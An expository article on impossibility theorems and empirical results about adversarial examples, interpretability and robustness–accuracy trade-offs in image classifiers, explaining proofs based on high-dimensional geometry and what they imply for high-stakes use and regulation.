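# Proved limits on the robustness and interpretability of neural networks, and what they mean for high-stakes use

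## What it means to prove that something about neural networks is impossible

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights, which a computer sets by working through examples. Companies and public bodies use such networks for medical diagnosis, driving, credit scoring and hiring. A small, deliberate change to an input can make a network give a wrong answer, and people often cannot find out why a network gave the answer it did. Engineers have worked on both problems for over a decade. Mathematicians ask whether some of these failures are unavoidable, so that no amount of engineering will remove them. If so, a hospital or an aircraft maker must choose whether to accept the risk, do without neural networks, or confine them to jobs where a failure does little harm.

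Some of the mathematicians have drawn practical conclusions from their proofs. In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) proved a limit on the stability of trained networks. They added that current techniques "may be illegal in certain key sectors", because the European Commission had just outlined a law that would require high-risk systems to be robust. A year later, in the University of Cambridge's *Mathematical paradox demonstrates the limits of AI*, Hansen called instability a major liability in disease diagnosis and autonomous vehicles, though the researchers also stressed that not all AI is inherently flawed. The matter is still open. CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research it funds, lists a current project in Edinburgh on the conditions under which attackers must succeed, and AI legislation is among the project's intended uses.

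### Networks, classifiers and adversarial examples

Most of the theorems concern networks built from a simple unit, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which computes max(0, x): a positive number passes through unchanged and a negative number becomes zero. Here is a complete network with two such units. It takes two numbers, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and computes

h₁ = max(0, 3a − 2b),  h₂ = max(0, b − a),  score = h₁ − 4h₂ − 0.5.

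The weights are the constants in these formulas. For a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, h₁ is 0.8, h₂ is 0 and the score is 0.3. A network that recognises photographs has millions of weights or more, in many layers, but much of its arithmetic is the same kind. Training starts with more or less arbitrary weights, compares the network's outputs with the right answers on a set of examples, and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the errors.

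A classifier is a function that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. The small network becomes a classifier once someone adds a rule that turns its score into a label, such as "alarm" if the score is above zero and "no alarm" otherwise. The input (0.6, 0.5) then gets the label "alarm". If a falls by 0.1 and b rises by 0.1, h₁ drops to 0.3, h₂ rises to 0.1 and the score falls to −0.6, so the label changes to "no alarm". If "alarm" was the right answer in both cases, the second input is an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the network gets it wrong.

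*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the exact definition. A point x from class c admits an ε-adversarial example if some point within distance ε of x gets a label other than c. The number ε (epsilon) is the perturbation size, the largest change an attacker may make, and its meaning depends on how distance is measured. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number in the input. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker changes two numbers by 0.1 each, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.1 and the ℓ2 distance is about 0.14.

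The choice matters much more for images. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Shafahi and colleagues illustrate their results with an ℓ2 size of 10. An attacker who spreads that evenly over such a picture changes each value by about 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is six or seven of the 255 brightness steps on an ordinary screen. The attacker could instead flip 100 values from fully dark to fully bright and leave the rest alone. In one example of such a change, researchers at the University of Iowa (2026) altered pixels in a photograph of a giant panda, and the model labelled it a bubble, although anyone can still see the panda.

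A network is robust at an input if no allowed small change to that input alters a correct output. The two-unit network is robust at (0.6, 0.5) for changes of ℓ∞ size up to 0.05. Its score never rises when a falls or b rises, so the lowest score an attacker can reach is at (0.55, 0.55), where the score is 0.05 and the label is still "alarm". This argument covers infinitely many inputs and is a small example of verification, which means proving that a given network has a stated property for every input in a stated set.

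### What people mean by interpretability

Interpretability is the degree to which people can find out how and why a network produces its outputs. Researchers can read every weight in a network and understand every operation, so Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, think the common description of networks as "black boxes" is not quite right. But researchers cannot easily connect millions of numbers to the things they care about, such as why a model mistook a cat for a dog. Rudner and Toner contrast this with a simplified autopilot made of if-then rules (if the nose drops, lift it), where an engineer can look back and see which condition triggered which action.

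Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers used "interpretability" to mean several different things, and sorted these into transparency and post-hoc explanation. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, as is possible with the two-unit network above. Looser definitions require only that each part of the model have a meaning, such as "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", or that people understand how the training procedure behaves. Lipton points out that a long enough list of rules, or a deep enough decision tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

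A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer and need not reveal the mechanism that produced it. Human doctors can offer only this kind of explanation. For a neural network, it may be a sentence of text, a set of similar past cases, or a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that would most affect the output if changed. Lipton warns that such explanations can mislead. Changing a single pixel may produce a very different saliency map, and a developer who tunes explanations to please users may end up with plausible but false ones.

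Lipton retells a case in which a model trained to predict death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. This was correct in the records, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would have received less of the treatment that had lowered their death rate. Measuring the model's accuracy on the old records would not have exposed this problem.

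### An old example: the flat map

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) defines an impossibility theorem as one showing that a problem "cannot be solved as described in the claim". Such a theorem rules out only what the claim describes. For example, a theorem much older than any about AI proves that no flat map of the globe can keep all distances to scale, but it doesn't rule out a map that keeps some of them to scale.

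The proof treats the Earth as a sphere 40,000 km around, so the North Pole is 10,000 km from every point on the equator. Two points on the equator that are 10,000 km apart therefore form a triangle with the pole whose sides are all 10,000 km long. A flat map that kept every distance to scale would show this as an equilateral triangle. The point on the equator halfway between the two corners is 5,000 km from each, so the map would have to place it at the middle of that side, which is about 8,660 km from the pole at the map's scale. On the globe that point is 10,000 km from the pole, so no flat map can show all these distances correctly.

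Textbooks usually credit this result to Leonhard Euler. *Map Drawing and Foliations of the Sphere* (Papadopoulos, 2020) shows that it already follows from Greek work on spherical triangles from the first or second century, and that Euler proved something stronger in 1775. *Curvature, cartography and pizzas slices* (Ozuch) derives it from Gauss's theory of curvature for every piece of the Earth's surface with some area, however small, so no improvement in cartography can get around it.

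People still navigate by flat maps. Mercator's map of 1569 preserves angles, so a ship's course on a constant compass bearing appears as a straight line, which is the property a navigator needs, but lands far from the equator look much too large. Other maps preserve areas, or the distances to one or two chosen points. The unavoidable error can also be too small to matter. If the sides of the triangle above were only 10 km long, the mismatch would be about a millimetre instead of 1,340 km. The theorem still applies to a city plan, but the error there is too small to notice.

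In one respect, the comparison with a ship's chart makes neural networks look safer than they are. An attacker deliberately searches for inputs on which a classifier fails, whereas nobody deliberately steers a ship to where its chart is least accurate.

### Five claims that go by the same name

People use the word "impossible" for at least five different claims about neural networks, and each calls for a different response.

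The most direct kind of impossibility proof shows that the desired network does not exist. Shafahi and colleagues prove that for some kinds of data every classifier, however it is built, must either get most inputs of some class wrong or have adversarial examples close to them. More training data or a larger budget cannot change that, but one might relax the requirement by accepting a smaller ε or letting the classifier answer "don't know". Shafahi and colleagues note, however, that an attacker could then push inputs into the "don't know" region.

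A weaker claim is that the network can exist, but only with some drawback. Robustness alone is easy to achieve, since a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust, though useless. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, describe a less trivial classifier that adds up all the pixel values in an image and answers 0 if the total is low and 1 if it is high. Over the set of all possible images, no classifier can be more robust than this one by more than a constant factor as the images grow, but it can only tell dark images from bright ones. In other theorems the drawback is lower accuracy, a need for more training data or a larger network, and a buyer can at least weigh these against the benefit.

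Some impossibility results concern networks that exist but that training does not find. Bastounis and colleagues construct classification problems that can be solved by an accurate and stable ReLU network whose dimensions depend on the data. They prove that training with a fixed architecture, meaning a number of layers and units chosen in advance, yields a network that is inaccurate or unstable. The University of Cambridge describes a stronger theorem, that for certain problems no algorithm can produce an accurate and stable network, regardless of computing power or the amount of data. Such limits are a reason to change the method where another could work, and to stay with problems where an algorithm is known to succeed.

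A network might also be safe without anybody being able to confirm it. Results of this kind go back to Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can decide, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop running. *Adversarial robustness of artificial intelligence* (Bungert, Higham and Thesing, 2026) describes a related result about interval networks, which are companion networks that quantify the uncertainty in an ordinary network's output. In one scenario, no algorithm can construct the best pair of them. An aircraft maker has to convince a regulator with evidence, so it may gain little from a network whose safety nobody can demonstrate.

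The remaining claim is that no method of explanation meets every demand on a stated list at once. Arrow's theorem on voting has the same form. With three or more candidates, no rule for combining voters' rankings into one satisfies all of a short list of reasonable conditions, though each condition can be satisfied singly. Somebody therefore has to choose which demand to give up. Some claimed impossibilities have not been proved. In the table that Brcic and Yampolskiy compiled, the "unexplainability" of AI is marked as not proven.

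### Three questions to put to any such theorem

For every theory it covers, *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, tracks the mathematical object under control, the assumptions, and what the theory leaves out. A similar check for impossibility theorems consists of three questions.

Dai and Gifford's theorem covers every possible way of sorting images into classes. They apply it even to a person who sits at a monitor and picks labels, assuming that at least half of all possible images would get no label. The theorem is therefore a poor argument against neural networks in particular, since it would still apply if a hospital replaced its network with a radiologist. The changes it treats as "small" affect a number of pixels proportional to the width of the image. That is a tiny share of the total, but such changes can be obvious to everyone,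 as when a line drawing of a parachute is laid over a photograph. The theorem of Bastounis and colleagues on fixed architectures is narrower. It applies specifically to neural networks, so it does not rule out avoiding the limit with other designs.

An impossibility proof may concern the worst case or the typical case. Bastounis and colleagues prove that infinitely many troublesome classification problems exist, but this doesn't show that reading chest X-rays is one of them. The distinction also applies to perturbations. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) studies systems that withstand large random changes to an input but fail under small chosen ones. An engineer who tested such a system with random noise would pass it. Whether that is a mistake depends largely on whether anyone has a motive to attack the system.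 Someone submitting a fraudulent insurance claim has such a motive, while a dusty camera lens involves no attacker.

The theorems make different assumptions about the data. Dai and Gifford count every possible grid of pixels equally. Nearly all such grids look like static, so a result about most of the images in a class might not apply to any photograph. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) also covers all classifiers, but it assumes that the data come from a smooth generative model, a function that turns random numbers into images and turns similar numbers into similar images. Shafahi and colleagues assume that the images of a class are fairly spread out, because their proof relies on concentration of measure, the tendency of high-dimensional volume to lie close to the boundary of any large region. They conclude that the question in their title is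 "ill-posed" because the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the choice of distance, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real photographs.

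## Whether high-dimensional geometry makes adversarial examples unavoidable

Shafahi and colleagues based that conclusion on several theorems. The simplest concerns points on a sphere, and its proof relies on concentration of measure and the isoperimetric inequality, two facts about high-dimensional spaces.

On a globe of radius 1, about 10% of the surface lies within 0.1 of the equator, measured along the surface. A sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions consists of all lists of n numbers whose squares add up to 1. When n is 1,000, about 99.8% of the surface lies within 0.1 of the equator. This is because a point's height above the equator is only one of its 1,000 numbers. The squares have to add up to 1, so a typical number is about 0.03 in size, and few points reach a height of 0.1. Nearly every point also lies close to any other cut through the sphere's centre, an effect called concentration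 of measure.

By the classical isoperimetric inequality, the sphere has the smallest area of all closed surfaces enclosing a given volume. The proof needs a version about how regions on a sphere grow. If a region covers at least half of the sphere, adding every point within a distance ε of it gives a region at least as large as the same expansion of a half sphere. A region with a ragged edge, or one in many scattered pieces, has more edge to grow from.

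### The proof on the sphere

Suppose the data of several classes lie on the sphere, and a classifier gives every point of the sphere a label. Pick a class c whose label covers at most half of the sphere. (At most one class can fail this condition.) Let V be the peak density of the data in class c, relative to data spread evenly over the whole sphere. Shafahi and colleagues prove that a random point of class c either gets the wrong label or has an adversarial example within distance ε, with probability at least

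1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

The proof has five steps.

1. The region labelled c covers at most half of the sphere, so the rest of the sphere, the "outside", covers at least half.
2. Enlarge the outside by ε. By the isoperimetric inequality, the enlarged region is at least as large as a half sphere enlarged by ε.
3. A half sphere enlarged by ε covers at least 1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere. This is concentration of measure with an exact number attached.
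4. A point of class c is safe only if it has the label c and lies more than ε from the outside. The safe points therefore make up at most √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere.
5. The data of class c are nowhere more than V times as dense as evenly spread data. The chance that a random point of the class is safe is therefore at most V times the safe area, and subtracting this from 1 gives the bound.

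Nothing in these steps depends on how the classifier works, so the theorem covers neural networks, decision trees and people alike.

With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the safe area is at most 0.42% of the sphere. If V = 2, at most 0.85% of the class is safe, so at least 99% of its points are misclassified or open to attack. If V = 1,000, the formula gives 1 − 4.2, which is negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The same is true for any V above about 236.

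In 1,000 dimensions, a class can have a peak density of 1,000 and still be widely spread. A class spread evenly over all the points more than 0.1 north of the equator reaches 84 degrees from the pole in every direction, yet it occupies so little of the surface that its V is nearly 1,300. A classifier that labels the whole northern hemisphere c gets every point of this class right, and no change of size 0.1 or less alters the label. So the lack of a result for dense classes is not just a weakness of the proof, since some of those classes really are safe.

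### From the sphere to images

An image with n values between 0 and 1 is a point in an n-dimensional cube. On the cube no single shape plays the part of the half sphere, so Shafahi and colleagues use an inequality that bounds the growth of a region without identifying the slowest-growing shape. For ℓ2 changes, the probability of an error or an adversarial example is at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε),

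where U is the peak density of the class relative to an even spread over the cube. The exponent here follows a correction by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, who found a misprint in the published statement.

The formula no longer contains the number of dimensions, while the cube's longest diagonal, √n, keeps growing as that number rises. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels the diagonal is 388, so a change of size ε = 10 is small. At that size the exponential is about 10⁻¹³⁶, and the theorem gives a guarantee for any class with U below about 10¹³⁸. A class can easily exceed that limit. If its pictures avoided the top 0.22% of the brightness range in each of their 150,528 values, and were otherwise spread evenly, U would be about 10¹⁴⁴.

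The same formula holds for ℓ∞ changes but is nearly useless there. An ℓ∞ change of 1 can turn any picture into any other, so only much smaller values of ε matter. At ε = 0.03, about eight brightness steps, the formula gives 1 − 5.3U, which is negative even for uniformly distributed data. Shafahi and colleagues note that one can construct regions that grow almost as slowly as the formula allows, so a better proof would not help much. For example, suppose a classifier checks only whether one value of the picture exceeds one half. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 10 can always move that value across one half, but an attacker who may change every value by up to 0.03 succeeds only if it was already within 0.03 of one half, which is true of 6% of uniformly distributed pictures. A sharper form of the bound gives a stronger result for classes to which the classifier assigns a very small share of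 the cube.

If attackers can change a limited number of values by any amount, the bound is 1 − 2U · exp(−ε²/n), where ε is now the number of values changed. For 1,500 of the 150,528 values (1%), the exponential is about three in ten million, but this bound also depends on U.

### Three definitions of an adversarial example

Other researchers have proved similar theorems with different definitions of success for the attacker. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues set three of them side by side:

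- *Changed prediction*: the classifier gives the altered input a different label from the original input.
- *Error region*: the classifier's label for the altered input is wrong for the altered input.
- *Corrupted instance*: the classifier's label for the altered input differs from the right label of the original.

If someone alters a handwritten 5 until it becomes a 6, and the classifier labels both images correctly, the change still counts as a successful attack under the changed-prediction and corrupted-instance definitions. It doesn't count under the error-region definition, by which a classifier that is always right has no adversarial examples. The three definitions nearly agree when the classifier is accurate and the change is too small to alter the correct label.

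Shafahi and colleagues use the corrupted-instance definition. Suppose the true classes are the northern and southern hemispheres, with data spread evenly over each, and a classifier labels every point correctly. Then V = 2, and by the calculation above at least 99% of the points have an adversarial example within 0.1. But all of these examples lie across the equator, where the other label is correct, so few people would say that anything had gone wrong. To conclude from the theorem that a classifier makes mistakes, one must also assume that changes of size ε don't alter the right answer.

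### Theorems with other assumptions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, avoid this problem by keeping the correct answer fixed. Their task is to tell apart two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3. They trained a ReLU network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million further points. They then ran an attack that kept each point on its own sphere. The attack found errors an average of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

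Gilmer and colleagues prove that a small error rate is enough to cause this. If any classifier misclassifies a fraction μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about z/√n, where z is the number of standard deviations that cuts off a fraction μ of a bell curve. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million gives about 0.21. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten thousand therefore only about doubles the distance. The 60 networks they trained for this comparison all came close to the limit.

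The theorem does not apply to a classifier with no errors, and such classifiers exist for this task. Gilmer and colleagues reached zero errors with a network whose units square their inputs, given unlimited training data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that uses a modest amount of data to produce a classifier that is nearly perfect, even under attack. There is also more room to improve robustness on real digits than on the spheres. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial set of errors that covers 1% of the data at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so it was far more fragile than its error rate required.

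Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report that Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) extended the argument from spheres to any data with strong enough concentration of measure. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) explains that the argument starts with the set of inputs the classifier gets wrong and enlarges it. On the sphere with n = 1,000, an error set covering 1% of the surface grows to cover half of it when enlarged by a distance of about 0.07, and a further 0.1 brings the coverage above 99.9%.

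Fawzi and colleagues apply the argument to the random numbers from which a generative model makes its images. If a random list of these numbers has at most a 50% chance of getting a particular label, then it has at most a 2.3% chance of both getting that label and lying more than a distance of 2 from the nearest list with a different label. A list of 1,000 such numbers, treated as a vector, has a length of about 32, so a step of 2 is short, and a smooth model turns it into a small change in the image. Dai and Gifford point out that the strength of the result depends on the model that generates the images.

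Dai and Gifford need no such model, since they count all possible pictures equally. They treat two pictures as neighbours if they differ in a single value, and apply an isoperimetric inequality to the resulting graph. For colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, their theorem implies that in any class containing at most half of all possible pictures, fewer than 0.07% keep their label under every change to 778 of the 150,528 values. The theorem also covers human labellers, so nearly every meaningful picture is a small change away from a meaningless one. Because people are not robust to every small change, Dai and Gifford conclude that a vision system that matches human sight should not be either.

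| Result | Data | Classifiers covered | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | On a sphere or in a cube, with limited peak density | All | Corrupted instance |
| Gilmer and colleagues | Spread evenly over two concentric spheres | All that make some errors | Error region |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any with strong concentration of measure | All that make some errors | Error region |
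| Fawzi and colleagues | Output of a smooth generative model | All | Changed prediction |
| Dai and Gifford | All possible pictures, counted equally | All | Changed prediction |

### Whether real images are spread out

All of these results require data that are spread out in some sense. Shafahi and colleagues doubted that having many pixels is enough to make adversarial examples unavoidable. They proved that if each pixel in the MNIST digits is replaced with a b by b block of identical pixels, the ℓ2 change needed to defeat every possible classifier grows by exactly the factor b. The change per pixel stays the same, so extra resolution alone makes no difference. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 values with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each. The photographs were far easier to attack, even after adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute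 at least part of the gap to U, because neighbouring pixels in the digits are strongly correlated, which crowds the digits into a small part of the cube.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked instead what properties data must have for a robust classifier to exist. They call data "concentrated" when it is packed into a tiny volume, which is almost the opposite of concentration of measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the less confusing term "localized".

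Suppose a classifier attacked with ℓ2 changes of up to ε still gets all but a fraction δ of the data right. Their necessary condition is that at least one class then has a fraction 1 − δ or more of its data inside a set of volume at most C · exp(−nε), where C is the volume of the region the classifier labels as that class. The proof strips a layer of thickness ε from that region, because only points deeper than ε are safe. In many dimensions, almost all of the volume is in the outer layer. For example, a ball of radius 0.9 in 1,000 dimensions has about 10⁻⁴⁶ of the volume of a ball of radius 1.

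Localization alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could be concentrated in the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. Each class must have its own set containing at least 1 − δ of its data, and at most a fraction γ of its data may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Under these conditions, some classifier gets at most δ + γ of the data wrong under attack. It assigns each class's label to all points within ε of that class's set and resolves any overlaps.

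Their example uses the same sphere as Shafahi and colleagues. One class lies entirely within 0.1 of a point P, and its density rises without limit towards P. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The unlimited density makes V infinite, so the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing. In 1,000 dimensions, nearly all of the second class lies about 90 degrees from P, so a boundary 45 degrees from P separates the classes, and more than 99.9% of the points stay on the correct side of it after any change of up to 0.6.

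Pal and colleagues also object to arguments that start from an error set, because people make errors too, such as confusing a badly written 5 with a 6, yet seem very robust to small changes. Their own theorem shows that a robust classifier exists but does not, in general, give a way to find it. They construct one for data near a few flat, low-dimensional surfaces, but add that real data might not have this structure.

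### Measurements at several resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether real classes of images are localized, and whether attacks get easier as resolution rises. Earlier studies had mostly compared different datasets or enlarged small pictures artificially. They shrank large pictures instead, so that each resolution showed the same things. Their datasets were VegSeed, with 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes; Food-30, with 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes; and ResynthDB, with 17,411 pictures from ten image generators, where the task is to tell which generator made each picture.

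To measure localization, they fitted a box around the images of each class, aligned with the directions in which those images vary, and computed λ = −ln(volume)/n. The geometric mean of the box's side lengths is then exp(−λ). For VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, so the mean side length fell from 0.45 to 0.05. For Food-30, λ rose from 0.82 to 2.27, and for ResynthDB from 1.28 to 2.70. The cube theorem gives a guarantee only if π times the mean squared change per value is larger than λ or very nearly as large. In the attacks on the most robust networks, this product was never above 0.0021, which is at least 300 times too small for the theorem to apply.

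The volumes are rough estimates. A box in so many dimensions needs more images than dimensions, so the researchers added altered copies, 100 for each of the 300 original photographs in a VegSeed class. Real seeds surely vary in ways that flips, crops and filters do not reproduce. Still, the gap is so wide that a moderate error in λ would not close it. The researchers did not test whether the classes are far enough apart to meet the sufficient condition of Pal and colleagues, because nobody knows a practical way to test this for real images.

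They trained four kinds of network on images 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels square. At each resolution, each kind had an undefended version and three defended ones, which used adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input, or a program that removes noise from the input. There were 192 networks in all. For each network they found the mean squared change at which attacks succeeded on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives the result for the most robust network in each case, converted into brightness steps (out of 255) per value and into total ℓ2 size.

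| Dataset | Steps per value, 64 pixels | Steps per value, 400 pixels | ℓ2 size, 64 pixels | ℓ2 size, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Attacks became easier in that each value needed a smaller change. The total ℓ2 size of the change rose, but by much less than the factor of 6.25 that would have kept the change per value constant.

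Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in geometry, the data or the networks. The proof about enlarged digits gives a reason to suspect the networks. Averaging each 4 by 4 block of pixels turns a 256 by 256 picture into a 64 by 64 one, which a network trained at that size can classify. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so fooling this combined classifier takes at least as large a mean squared change as fooling the 64 by 64 network directly. For VegSeed, the most robust network trained at 256 by 256 was fooled by a mean squared change nine times smaller than the 64 by 64 network required. The combined classifier would use less detail, and the low-resolution networks were typically less accurate on unaltered pictures. But a more robust classifier for the larger pictures evidently exists, so geometry cannot have made that loss of robustness unavoidable.

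The same researchers studied attackers who want a particular wrong label. They prove that, on the cube, the extra change needed to get that label tends to zero as a fraction of the total change as the dimension grows. The proof assumes that each label covers at least a fixed share of the cube. The result is informative only if the density of the data is limited, a condition that their own measurements contradict. In the experiments on VegSeed, the mean squared change needed to produce a chosen label was 3.8 times that needed to produce any wrong label at 64 pixels, and 2.3 times at 400. The ratio also fell for Food-30, but it rose slightly for ResynthDB, from 3.5 to 3.9.

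### Random noise and chosen changes

Concentration of measure also explains why the networks that Sutton and colleagues studied withstand large random changes but not small, deliberately chosen ones. They prove that if an n-dimensional input lies at a distance ε from a flat stretch of the boundary between two labels, random noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius δ carries it across the boundary with probability at most ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2). For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions, and a δ of five times ε, that probability is less than 1 in 10²⁷. A random direction in so many dimensions is almost always nearly perpendicular to the shortest path to the boundary, just as a random point on a high-dimensional sphere is almost always close to the equator.

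They then trained networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with a typical accuracy of 96% on new images. A chosen change fooled the networks on 90% of those images. The researchers added 2,000 samples of random noise to each vulnerable image. With noise up to twice the size of the smallest successful attack, at least one sample changed the label for 0.2% of the images. This rose to 2.6% at five times the size and 41% at ten times. ResNet50, a widely used network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, was vulnerable to chosen changes on 94% of images, but noise ten times the size of the smallest successful attack affected only 2.5% of those.

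If the boundaries were flat, the formula would give a failure rate of at most 0.02% on the CIFAR-10 images at ten times the attack size. The actual rate was much higher, which means that real boundaries curve or that the attack often missed a shorter route. Adding random noise during training did little to protect the networks. On CIFAR-10, it left them about as easy to attack and considerably less accurate.

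### How far the geometric argument reaches

Geometry might still explain the fragility of networks through their weights, with no assumption about the data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves that, for a fixed input and a network with random weights, a small change to the input flips the sign of the output with high probability. The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality for rotations. If every first-layer unit sees all d input values, the change is on the order of 1/√d of the input's length. The theorem applies only to networks before training, and training might remove the weakness or make it worse.

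For data as evenly spread as the theorems require, no new design and no amount of computing power will produce a robust classifier. Nobody has shown that photographs or medical scans are spread that evenly, and the measurements at several resolutions suggest that photographs are not. A regulator therefore can't cite these theorems as proof that an image classifier has to be fragile. Until someone measures how far apart the classes lie, a manufacturer can't cite Pal and colleagues as proof that a robust one exists either. The experiments show more clearly that the networks people train today are fragile. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked 192 networks, and changes averaging less than seven brightness steps per value were enough to fool every one of them on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

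## What robustness costs in accuracy, data and network size

Even when the data make a robust classifier possible, its developers may have to accept lower accuracy, collect more training examples or use a larger network. Theorems from 2018 to 2021 show how large these trade-offs can be in simplified models of the data. Results from adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, give some idea of the trade-offs in practice.

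Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each input by up to ε.

### Accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a task in which clean and robust accuracy conflict. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one reliable feature, which equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small.

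With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. But an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by that much towards the wrong label, and the average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The attacker can't flip the sign of the reliable feature, because that takes a change of more than 1.

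Tsipras and colleagues prove that if ε is at least 2η, any classifier with a clean error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p). After the attack, the weak features follow exactly the distribution that belongs to the opposite label. An attacked input with a correct reliable feature therefore looks just like an unattacked input from the other class with a misleading one. A classifier that gets one of them right gets the other wrong. Let u be the classifier's error rate on unattacked inputs with a misleading reliable feature, and v its error rate on all other unattacked inputs. Then

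δ = (1 − p)u + pv,  robust accuracy ≤ pu + (1 − p)v.

Because p is at least ½, 1 − p is at most p²/(1 − p), so robust accuracy is at most p/(1 − p) times δ.

With p = 0.95, the reliable feature is wrong on 5% of unattacked inputs. A classifier with a clean error rate of 1% misclassifies at most a fifth of those. Under attack, 95% of inputs look like them but have the opposite label, so the classifier is right on at most a fifth, and its robust accuracy is at most 19%. If the clean error rate is 4%, the limit is 76%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack. More training data would not remove this conflict between accuracy and robustness, because it comes from the task itself.

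The theorem uses the corrupted-instance definition, so the original label still counts as right after an attack. However, even an observer who knew the exact distributions would assign almost every attacked input in the example to the other class. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) separates "consistent" attacks, which leave an input's true score unchanged, from inconsistent ones. Consistent attacks exist even for classifiers that only add up weighted features. Suppose the inputs have 10,000 dimensions and a length of about 1, and the learned weights point about 8 degrees away from the correct direction. By the paper's formula, a consistent attack of ℓ2 size 0.1 then changes the classifier's label for more than 80% of inputs. A stricter definition therefore weakens the case that robustness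 must conflict with accuracy, but adversarial examples still exist under it.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image classes lie too far apart for accuracy and robustness to conflict in this way. They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels in four datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1. Like their paper, the table leaves out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

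| Dataset | Usual attack size | Smallest gap between training images | Smallest gap between a test and a training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every gap between classes is more than twice the attack size. If all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is always right, and it stays right after any change smaller than r because the input is still closer to its own class than to any other. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is "not intrinsic" to image classification.

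The classifier in this proof requires access to every member of every class, including the test images. Gaps between samples can also be much larger than the gaps between their classes. The task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the separation test, even though the trade-off provably holds there. Among 50,000 random points from the example above, any two with different labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, which is over 60 times the attack size. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution, but the measurements do show that nothing in these test sets forces a conflict between the two.

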